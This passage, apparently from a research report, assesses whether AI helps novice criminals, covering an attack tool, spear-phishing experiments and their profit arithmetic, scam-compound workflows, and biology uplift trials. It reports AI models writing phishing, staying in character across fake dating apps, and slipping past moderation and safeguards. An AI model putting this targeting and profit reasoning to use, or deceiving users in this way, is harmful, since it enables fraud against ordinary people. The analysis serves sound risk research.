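The FBI has given some reason to suspect newcomers. In November, it warned that "a variety of" attackers had been using ARTEX, a free attack program released in July, since at least August. It also said that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once (alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning*, 2026). This second claim is about what the program makes possible and doesn't show how skilled its users have been.

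Some of the most prominent attackers identified so far are established groups. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX in an attack that tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. The security company CrowdStrike linked a China-based group to another campaign, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine of them. These groups were capable before ARTEX existed, and the program seems to have let them attack many more targets.

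But analysts are much better at recognising groups they have followed for years. A newcomer has no known name or earlier attacks to compare, so a list of known culprits will contain mostly established groups even if most attackers are new. AI makes attackers harder to identify, because a novice and a government team using the same program may now leave similar traces.

The spread of ARTEX doesn't settle the question either. A search of internet data up to late November found 8,427 publicly visible control panels for the program, about 90% of which first appeared after its developer withdrew it in October. They could belong to thousands of new attackers or to a smaller number of people running several copies each. Researchers and security testers also run some of them.

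Arrests would let investigators check whether a suspect had hacked anyone before and what training they had. But according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the FBI announced no arrests or charges with its December warning and did not identify who was responsible.

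## Phishing emails written by AI

Ordinary phishing sends the same message to thousands of people. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, for instance by mentioning a project they are working on. It fools a larger share of recipients, but somebody has to research each target and write each email. Generative AI can do both. Researchers can compare it with skilled people fairly easily, by sending volunteers emails written by each and counting how many click.

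### An early tie with human experts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people in and around universities for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of email.

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
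|---|---|
| Generic spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI system searched the web for each person, wrote a profile of them and used it to compose an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

This was an early, small experiment. With about 25 people in each group, its results are consistent with the AI emails being up to 28 percentage points better or worse than the expert ones. The experts, who were the researchers themselves, also sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join a research project, so their result depends heavily on that topic. Click rates can vary widely by topic. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing tests, describes an experiment with 7,225 students in which 13.3% clicked on average, but 37.3%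 clicked on a message about a threat to their course registration.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) later worked with the news agency Reuters to send 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on at least one. Nobody received a human-written email, so the test can't show whether AI did better than a person would have. The AI also had human help. According to MediaPost, Reuters journalists picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen drafts.

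### A larger test that the expert won

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much bigger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university. The team used fairly small open-weight models to research people and write to them. For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise spent seven minutes on each of 100 randomly chosen people, using the same kind of public information.

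| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 10.0% |
| Tailored by the expert | 24.2% |

AI made little difference to generic emails. Tailoring by AI probably had a smaller effect than Czybik and colleagues conclude when they say it almost tripled the click rate, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online, who clicked less. A fairer comparison is with employees who did have public information, about 6% of whom clicked on generic emails, against 10% for emails tailored by AI and 24% for the expert's.

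This is better evidence than the tie in the 2024 experiment, because the groups were larger and the expert wrote a separate email to each person. But the small models were weaker than the best available at the time, and models have improved since, so the expert's lead may have shrunk or disappeared. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all four rates.

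### What a tie is worth to a novice and an expert

If AI now matches a human expert, the 2024 click rates imply that a novice who could otherwise send only generic spam would go from 12% to 54%, while the expert would stay at 54%. AI would therefore narrow the gap between them, much as it did in the call centre.

Generative AI saves expert phishers time. When Heiding and colleagues researched and wrote tailored emails by hand, each took about 34 minutes, so an expert could write about 70 in a 40-hour week. Their AI system cost about four cents per email and needed almost no human time. An expert using it can tailor a separate email to each person on a list of thousands.

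A novice with the same system can do that too, so the novice's emails are as convincing and as cheap to produce as an expert's. Any difference in income then has to come from something else, such as a better target list or a more reliable way to turn passwords into money.

However, none of these experiments studied how novices use AI. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their system took 260 hours to build and that copying it would require intermediate programming skills. Coding agents have probably reduced that work since. A novice can also ask a chatbot for one email at a time and get writing as good as an expert's, but without the scale that experts gain from an automated system.

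Some novices may not need much help with the writing. In a pilot study of text messages, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), people found GPT-4's tailored messages comparable to those of novice student writers. AI may mostly save time for someone who writes fluently and already has the target's details, but someone writing in a language they barely speak has much more to gain from it.

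### When automation pays for itself

The journal version of the 2024 experiment, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), estimates the profit from each kind of email. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figures for how often a click leads to a theft, so they used one from online marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale or similar result. They assume that each theft brings in $136. A click is then worth about $3.20 on average, and an email that 54% of people click on is worth about $1.73.

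The next step is to subtract the costs. These are the figures for someone who could otherwise earn $2.25 an hour, the study's estimate of the global average wage:

| Per email | Expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Value of the working time | $1.13 (30 minutes) | $0.04 (1 minute) |
| Computing and web addresses | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Profit | about $0.60 | about $1.63 |

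Building the system also takes 260 hours of programming, which costs $16,120 at $62 an hour. Dividing that by $1.63 gives a break-even point of about 9,900 emails. This result depends heavily on the share of clicks that lead to a theft, a figure borrowed from marketing. If the share is 7.9%, the system pays for itself after about 2,800 emails, but at 0.6% it takes about 46,000.

AI phishing takes more emails to match the profit of an expert working by hand than to break even. It earns about $1.03 more per email than the expert does, so it catches up after about 16,000 emails. Heiding and colleagues put the number at around 5,000, which doesn't match their own figures.

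At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, the expert would lose more than $15 on each email and would earn more in a legal job. Using the AI would still yield a profit of about $1.09 per email. Automation could therefore make tailored phishing worthwhile for people in rich countries who previously had no financial reason to try it. A novice who rents a finished system also avoids the $16,120 cost, so they could profit from a much smaller campaign.

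The calculation overstates the expert's time. It counts 30 minutes for every email, but the experts in the experiment wrote one email and sent it to the whole group. Spread over 25 people, that is just over a minute each, about the same as the AI. An attacker whose targets all share an interest may therefore gain little from automation. Automation helps far more when the targets have little in common.

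### Which victims are worth the effort

Before AI, most people received only crude, generic phishing. Herley explains why in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take some work for each person. For example, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's account of his talk.

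Suppose a mass mailer reaches a million people and averages one cent from each, or $10,000 in total. Someone who can tailor only 500 emails in the same time has to average $20 per target to earn as much. Targeted attackers therefore need unusually valuable victims. Herley adds that a few people must hold most of the value and that the attacker must be able to tell who they are. Otherwise most of the work goes into people who aren't worth targeting.

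We can use the experiments to estimate how valuable a victim has to be. Tailoring pays when:

extra chance of a click × value of a click > cost of tailoring

The table uses the click rates from the German university, with 6% for generic emails, and the two wages from Heiding and colleagues.

| Who tailors the email | Cost per email | Extra clicks per 100 emails | Minimum value of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
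| Expert on the average US wage | $4.03 | 18 | $22 |
| Expert on the global average wage | $0.26 | 18 | $1.50 |
| AI | $0.03 | 4 | $0.75 |

If an average click is worth $3.20, an expert earning US wages should tailor emails by hand only for people whose clicks are worth at least about seven times that. With AI, tailoring is profitable even for people whose clicks are worth a quarter of the average, which includes ordinary people with modest savings. An expert earning the global average wage could already target these people profitably, so for that expert AI mainly removes the limit on how many people they can reach.

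Rich targets may still be worth an expert's own time. In the German experiment, the expert got 14 more clicks per 100 emails than the AI did. Even at US wages, that justifies spending seven minutes on each email if a click is worth more than about $29. An expert could therefore let AI handle ordinary victims and write to the richest by hand. AI can also save time by helping to find the richest, since research took 23 of the 34 minutes in the manual test. If the newest models write as well as the expert did, writing by hand no longer gets more clicks, but an expert still benefits from knowing what to do with a rich victim.

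A finding by Czybik and colleagues suggests that judgement still mattered with the small models. Only 6.3% of the employees with the most public information about them clicked on AI-tailored emails, compared with more than 12% of the others. The AI tended to use specific details less directly when it had many to choose from.

### From a click to stolen money

None of these experiments measured what people did after clicking. A phisher usually also needs the person to type a password into a fake website, and then has to get into the account and take something of value. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which recommends measuring leaked passwords as well as clicks.

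Many services ask for a second proof of identity when someone signs in, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password may not be enough. Banks also stop some payments. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the Reuters test had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

Spam filters may be less of an obstacle. Czybik and colleagues had the university's filter let their emails through during the experiment, but when they tested the filter on 3,949 of their emails, it flagged only one.

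Even before AI, novices could buy or rent phishing kits, which include ready-made fake login pages. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing Threat Trends Report, Vol. 8* (2026) still lists rented kits among current threats. For a novice with a kit for the technical work and AI for the writing, the main remaining bottleneck is getting the money out.

### How much real phishing uses AI

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to look for AI-written text in real malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They calibrated their detection methods on emails sent before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI wrote about half of all spam by April 2025. It wrote only about 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster poses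 as an executive or supplier to get a company to pay.

The lead researcher told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mostly using AI to correct their writing and had not changed their strategies.

More recent estimates vary widely. SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* reports that the security training company Hoxhunt found AI wrote only 1% to 4% of phishing for most of 2025, but 56% of the phishing that got past filters that December. Another company, Kaseya, cites a figure of 83% in ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*. These companies sell protection against phishing, and they don't all count the same kinds of email. Phishers are probably using AI more, but we can't tell how much more from these figures.

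Phishing overall seems to be rising, though not everywhere. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint detected 1.5 times as much phishing worldwide as a year earlier, and 4.5 times as much in Europe. AI's ability to write in many languages might explain some of the difference. But APWG (2026), an industry group that tracks phishing, reports that one of its members saw a slight fall in early 2026. None of these counts separates new phishers from established ones sending more.

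There seem to be no public figures on whether phishers now steal more money per email than before. Calculating that would require the number of emails sent, including those that filters blocked, and the losses they caused. If the number of emails rose by half and total losses stayed the same, the average loss per email would fall by a third. Competition among phishers for the same victims could cause such a fall, but so could better protection at banks.

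## Romance and investment scams

In a romance-baiting scam, also known as "pig butchering", a stranger befriends or courts someone online over weeks of conversation and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Most of the work is chatting by text, so AI could help a great deal. It might let a lone beginner do what used to take a team, or let existing teams do the same work with fewer people.

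*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews from 2022 to 2025 with 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 had senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

### Who does what in a scam compound

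Organised gangs run many of these scams from compounds where the workers also live. *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute, UNICRI, puts the number of people in these compounds at 300,000 or more. Many workers came for what they thought was a legitimate job. Managers use violence, threats and inflated debts to make them stay and meet quotas.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
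|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Workers send texts to "wrong numbers" and set up fake dating profiles | Low-level workers |
| Conversation | An invented friend or partner, apparently rich, writes every day for weeks or months | Low-level workers |
| False investment | The victim pays into a fake trading site, sees invented profits and may withdraw a small sum | Senior staff |
| Larger payments | The scammer urges the victim to invest more, then demands fees when they try to withdraw | Senior staff |
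| Moving the money | Launderers pass it through long chains of transactions | Specialists in the gang or outside it |

Workers ask early on about a victim's job, family and investments, and the team drops people who seem poor or suspicious. Once a victim trusts the invented person, the worker has to hand the conversation over to someone senior.

In one Myanmar division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two steps. The other 13% handled the investment stage, management, money laundering and technology. Other divisions may split the work differently.

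The gangs made novices useful before they had chatbots. They give new workers training and a playbook of messages to copy and paste, so the workers need little social skill. The playbook helps them roughly as the AI assistant helped new staff in the call centre. A chatbot therefore helps these workers less than it would help a beginner without a playbook.

### What the gangs use AI for

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked interviewees about AI. All 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work.

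Translation is one of the main uses of AI in these scams. It lets workers write fluently to victims in languages they don't speak, including Arabic, Spanish and French, which gives a gang many more people to target. AI can also help scammers make first contact. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf.

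To use AI in conversation, most workers pasted in the victim's messages and copied out a suggested reply. A few operations were testing whether this let one worker handle several victims at once, but Gressel and colleagues had no reports of AI running the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly found that offenders, including a Cambodian scam network, were adding AI to their existing methods.

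Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 fake dating apps and to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented people sent about 2.36 million messages in chats with at least 25,000 real people. Matching that output would have taken about 230 workers, each typing one message a minute for 12 hours a day.

The studio still needed gig workers, who accounted for about a quarter of the profiles. They made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the app was genuine. A smaller AI model suggested replies for the workers to send.

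In the compounds, by contrast, workers routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. Fraudsters also use fake videos of celebrities and executives to promote investments. Voice cloning is used in "distress" scams, where a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims in the United States reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That is a small sum for online fraud, but a distress call doesn't require weeks of conversation, so it may suit a lone offender better than romance-baiting does.

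AI also writes software, but this may not save the scam compounds much money. One trafficking victim had heard that a copy of a fake investment site, including its source code, cost just over $200.

Some gangs also use AI to manage their workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to create fake personas, translate messages and forge documents. The network also used it to keep records of workers' debts and fines and to make job advertisements promising flights, meals and visas, so it evidently still needed workers.

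### A test of trust

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could win someone's trust over a week. They told 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One stranger was a person, and the other was an AI system, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that paused before answering and made small typing mistakes. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

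The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). They also sent the AI most of their messages, and several described it as a good listener. About 46% installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% who installed the one the human recommended.

Those percentages amount to about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. This gap would be statistically significant on an exact test only if all four people who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The apps also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. Installing either one is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

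The human strangers were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties. The trial therefore compared AI with near-novices. It suggests that a beginner would do better to let AI handle the conversation, at least with volunteers who have agreed to keep chatting. It can't show whether AI would outperform a scam-compound worker with months of practice. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably have done better than the staff.

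### Whether AI-linked scams earn 4.5 times as much

Jacqueline Burns Koven of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, told a US Senate committee that scams with links to AI took in $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). Two months later, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI-enhanced fraud was 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The announcement doesn't explain how INTERPOL got this number, but it matches the ratio between the Chainalysis figures. If the number came from Chainalysis, "profitable" is the wrong word, because Chainalysis measured scams' revenue, not their costs.

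Chainalysis counts a scam as AI-linked if it can see cryptocurrency payments from the scam to Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models. A gang that pays for ChatGPT with a bank card would not count. Since all 34 insiders used ChatGPT, the group without AI links probably includes many scams that use AI. The comparison is therefore between scams that buy from these sellers with cryptocurrency and scams that don't.

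Large gangs are more likely to buy AI tools. They have more conversations to speed up, can spread the cost over more victims, and may already buy other services from the same markets. Suppose 100 large gangs take $5 million each, 900 small ones take $400,000 each, and AI doesn't change what any of them take. If half of the large gangs and one in 20 of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers will average about $2.8 million, 4.3 times the average of about $650,000 for the rest, only because more of the buyers are large.

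Other figures in the testimony suggest that the size of the operations explains much of the gap. Scams whose operators bought phishing kits took 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those whose operators bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. This is probably because large operations buy kits and many tiny ones don't. A kit is unlikely to make the same scammer 688 times as productive.

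AI-linked scams received about nine times as many transfers a day as other scams (35.1 against 3.89) and had about nine times the median daily revenue ($4,838 against $518), so the typical transfer was about the same size in both groups. Burns Koven also suggests that AI makes the larger scams more persuasive, but the difference seems to be more in the number of payments than in how much each victim could be persuaded to send.

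A better test would use payment records to track gangs before and after they first bought AI tools, as economists did with workers in the call centre.

### Losses that victims report

Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025 and $929 million to romance and similar confidence scams, according to the FBI. Romance-baiting can be counted as investment fraud because it ends in a fake investment. Chainalysis estimates that cryptocurrency scams of all kinds took $17 billion worldwide. INTERPOL gives a much larger figure of $442 billion for all fraud, but describes it as "one estimate" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*).

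The FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI, which allows a rough comparison of losses per complaint:

| Type of fraud in 2025 | Complaints mentioning AI | Average loss | Other complaints | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | 68,628 | $117,000 |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $30,000 | 22,533 | $40,000 |

In the FBI's figures, the average loss per complaint was about a quarter higher with AI in investment fraud and about a quarter lower in romance fraud. Both differences are far smaller than the 4.5-fold difference from Chainalysis, although that is measured per operation rather than per complaint. The romance category also includes voice-cloning distress scams, which may lower its average for AI cases.

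These labels depend on what victims noticed. Someone who chatted for two months with a worker pasting replies from ChatGPT may never suspect it, and some scammers try to hide it. OpenAI found that operations probably based in Cambodia were telling its model to remove long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Investment losses involving AI were therefore probably much larger than the $632 million that victims linked to it.

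Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025, while losses rose by 25% to $7.2 billion, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. AI could have this effect if it made talking to victims less work, because less wealthy people would then be worth a scammer's time. But the FBI has also been running an operation against these scams, which it credits with preventing more than $500 million in losses since 2024. If the operation reached victims before they had sent all their money, that would lower the average too.

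### Getting the money out

Cryptocurrency was involved in 84% of the investment losses reported to the FBI. It suits scammers because payments cross borders almost instantly. But the payments leave a public trail, and Burns Koven points out that many of these assets can be frozen. The hard part is turning the cryptocurrency into ordinary money without losing it or getting caught.

Gangs can hire specialists to launder their money. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion. Many launderers advertise on "guarantee" markets, which hold a customer's payment in escrow so that strangers can do business. Sellers also build up reviews there. When US sanctions and account removals disrupted one of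 the largest markets, Huione, its sellers carried on elsewhere.

Laundering is therefore less of a bottleneck than if every scammer had to arrange it alone. A newcomer could, in principle, find a launderer just as they might rent a phishing kit. But they would have to give up part of their takings and avoid getting cheated. A gang that brings in money every week can probably negotiate better terms.

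The dating-app studio largely avoided the problem. It sold users the virtual coins they needed to keep chatting, and could send their payments to outside payment companies. That income would look much like any other app's. This kind of fraud takes small sums from many people and doesn't need a skilled person to talk a victim out of their savings, so AI could do a larger share of the work.

### Smaller gangs or lone scammers

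If AI took over all the scripted conversation in the Myanmar division, about 260 of its 300 staff would no longer be needed. Each of the remaining 40 would then account for as many victims as seven or eight people do now. The gang might need even fewer than 40, because some of them mainly supervise the staff AI would replace.

A gang that automates in this way keeps its launderers, its website and its best closers, but has far fewer people to house and guard and fewer buildings for the police to raid. It could spend the savings on pursuing more victims or keep the money as profit. In this case AI mainly replaces low-skilled labour, and the benefit goes to whoever already controls the rest of the business.

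But the same arithmetic suggests that one person could match a team of seven or eight, if they could do all the remaining jobs. They can buy a fake site and hire a launderer, but they would still have to persuade victims to hand over large sums. The gangs leave this to senior specialists because a mistake can waste weeks of work. When AI has done those weeks of work for a few dollars, a mistake wastes less, so a lone scammer could accept losing many victims at this stage.

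A lone scammer may also have more reason than a compound to pay for AI that automates the work, because it would save the scammer's own time, while a compound would be replacing workers it barely pays.

Most of the direct evidence is still about organised groups. The networks that OpenAI describes had staff, and so did the dating-app studio. The closest thing to evidence of newcomers is a 2025 case that Anthropic mentions, in which someone offered other scammers a bot that wrote dating-app messages. This shows there was a market for such help, but not whether the customers were beginners. Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025* reports an INTERPOL forecast that fraud will grow sharply over the next three to five years, partly because of "low barriers to entry", but the forecast is not a count of new offenders.

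Lone scammers would also be hard to spot. Investigators can recognise a network by its many connected accounts, but one person asking for help with affectionate messages looks like an ordinary user. When Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three common moderation tools, the tools correctly identified none of them. Refusals probably discourage beginners in other kinds of crime, but models rarely refuse when each request looks harmless. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled.

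The documented cases therefore support the view that AI has so far helped established groups most, but they are weak evidence that few people are trying this alone. Payment records could help settle the question. Chainalysis should see many new scams with small takings if newcomers are arriving in large numbers, and existing scams receiving more payments if gangs are replacing their workers with AI.

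## Biology: novices at the bench, novices at a computer, and trained scientists

Making a biological weapon takes weeks or months of laboratory work that very few people know how to do, whereas a scammer whose approach fails can write to someone else the same afternoon. AI companies worry that their models could help more people do this laboratory work. In June 2025, OpenAI expected some of its upcoming models to reach a high level of biological risk and was concerned about "novice uplift" (Fortune, 2025).

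Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless laboratory work and written questions that call for some of the same skills. The two kinds of test have given very different results.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, the largest public trial of its kind when the paper appeared. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading chatbots of the time and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

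Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Together, the five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

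Most of the smaller results slightly favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

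The researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped modestly or not at all, but it probably didn't triple the chance of success. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

### What nine completions can show

The researchers expected about 19% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, so they also expected AI to more than double the completion rate. Only nine people finished, far fewer than the researchers had planned for. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

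The main result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting completions by three-quarters to multiplying them by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few completions had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but it does little to show that mid-2025 chatbots made no difference.

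A determined person could spend longer than the study's eight weeks. With more time, the AI group might have turned its progress on the early steps into finished work, or both groups might have stayed stuck at the same hard step. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the participants' job easier than a real offender's in one important respect.

### Skill that people learn by doing

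A common explanation for results like these is tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist can see that cells look unhealthy, or handle a sample without contaminating it, but may struggle to explain how. Even a chatbot trained on every textbook may be unable to teach these skills. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video can show what to do with one's hands.

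Tacit knowledge doesn't explain everything. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. People with AI did slightly worse on the DNA task, much of which involves choosing the right pieces on a computer. They placed their first orders sooner, but the chatbots often gave them wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, so they got the correct materials only about as often as the other group.

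Part of the problem was that the chatbots made mistakes that novices couldn't recognise. This is less reassuring than a lack of tacit knowledge, because developers can fix a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already make far fewer.

Using the chatbots also lowered people's opinion of them. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to find AI less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a chatbot a picture of their work, so some may have missed the chatbots' most useful advice.

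The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a more positive account of its own laboratory studies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a chatbot, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gives no success rates and doesn't say how novices without AI did, so these findings don't show how much the chatbot helped.

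The link with heavier use is also hard to interpret, because people who persist may both ask more questions and finish more experiments, even if the answers don't help. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in their cell-growing task and didn't find it.

### Novices at a computer

In a computer-based study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect. They tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered many written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had studied technical subjects and could program, usually did one coding task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

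AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this appears to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. That is still a very large gain, although the novices with AI were wrong more than four times out of five.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The experts could use the internet but not AI. On questions about human pathogens, the novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while the experts scored 31%. In molecular biology, the experts still scored higher, with 33% against 25% for novices with AI.

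This comparison shows that AI can make up for missing knowledge on a test. It doesn't show whether novices gain more from AI than experts do, because the experts didn't have access to it. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

AI working alone often beat novices using it. In molecular biology it scored 49%, about twice the score of novices with AI. Many of them would have scored higher by copying its answers. Similarly, participants in the live hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied often limited what the AI could do. Novices with AI did beat the best AI alone on one general test, but a few participants had found questions from that test posted in full online.

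On one long virology task, novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they think this removed most of AI's benefit because people no longer had to find the right source. The result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But if their explanation is right, AI's main benefit on such tasks is finding the relevant knowledge, and people who already have that knowledge gain much less.

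About 90% of participants showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards did almost nothing to prevent dangerous use. That seems too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, not trying to build anything. Companies have also strengthened their biology safeguards since the study. Still, the finding suggests that safeguards in mid-2025 did little to keep specialised knowledge from curious beginners.

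AISI found an effect of similar size when it asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions. The odds of writing a workable set were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for people using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Both trials used much the same models from mid-2025, so newer models can't explain the difference. Refusals can't explain it either, since the chatbots in the laboratory trial ran without classifiers and their users still rarely finished.

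A more likely reason is that people in the laboratory still had to carry out the experiment after finding a correct answer. A wrong answer on a test loses one mark, but a wrong choice of materials in the laboratory can waste a week, and participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt to produce the virus. Moderate improvements were also easier to detect on the written tests because each person answered many questions, while each person in the laboratory either finished the core tasks or didn't.

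The two results can both be true, and together they suggest who gains most. Suppose a project needs a sound plan and then successful laboratory work, and AI helps only with the plan. Except for the novice's planning rates, which echo Zhang and colleagues' results, the numbers here are invented:

| | Novice | Trained scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sound plan without AI | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of a sound plan with AI | 17% | 60% |
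| Chance of carrying out a sound plan | 5% | 60% |
| Overall chance of success without AI | 0.25% | 30% |
| Overall chance of success with AI | 0.85% | 36% |

AI improves the novice's planning by 12 percentage points and the scientist's by 10. The novice's overall chance of success more than triples but rises by only 0.6 points, while the scientist's rises by 6, because the scientist is far more likely to be able to carry out a better plan. A study that tested only planning would therefore find skill-levelling, even though the scientist's overall gain is larger.

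### Tests with trained biologists

An early study suggested the same thing. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students, randomly assigning them either GPT-4 or the internet alone. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI later tested GPT-4o with experts and novices and still rated its biological risk as low. Both models are now far out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

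More recent evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe their tests of a new model. For its June 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six PhD-level biologists, each with a specialist in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts on plant diseases, and three were general microbiologists.

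Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

Six teams are weak evidence for that reading. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. If specialists still had a small advantage, that result would be less likely but could still easily happen. Every team also used AI, so the results don't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

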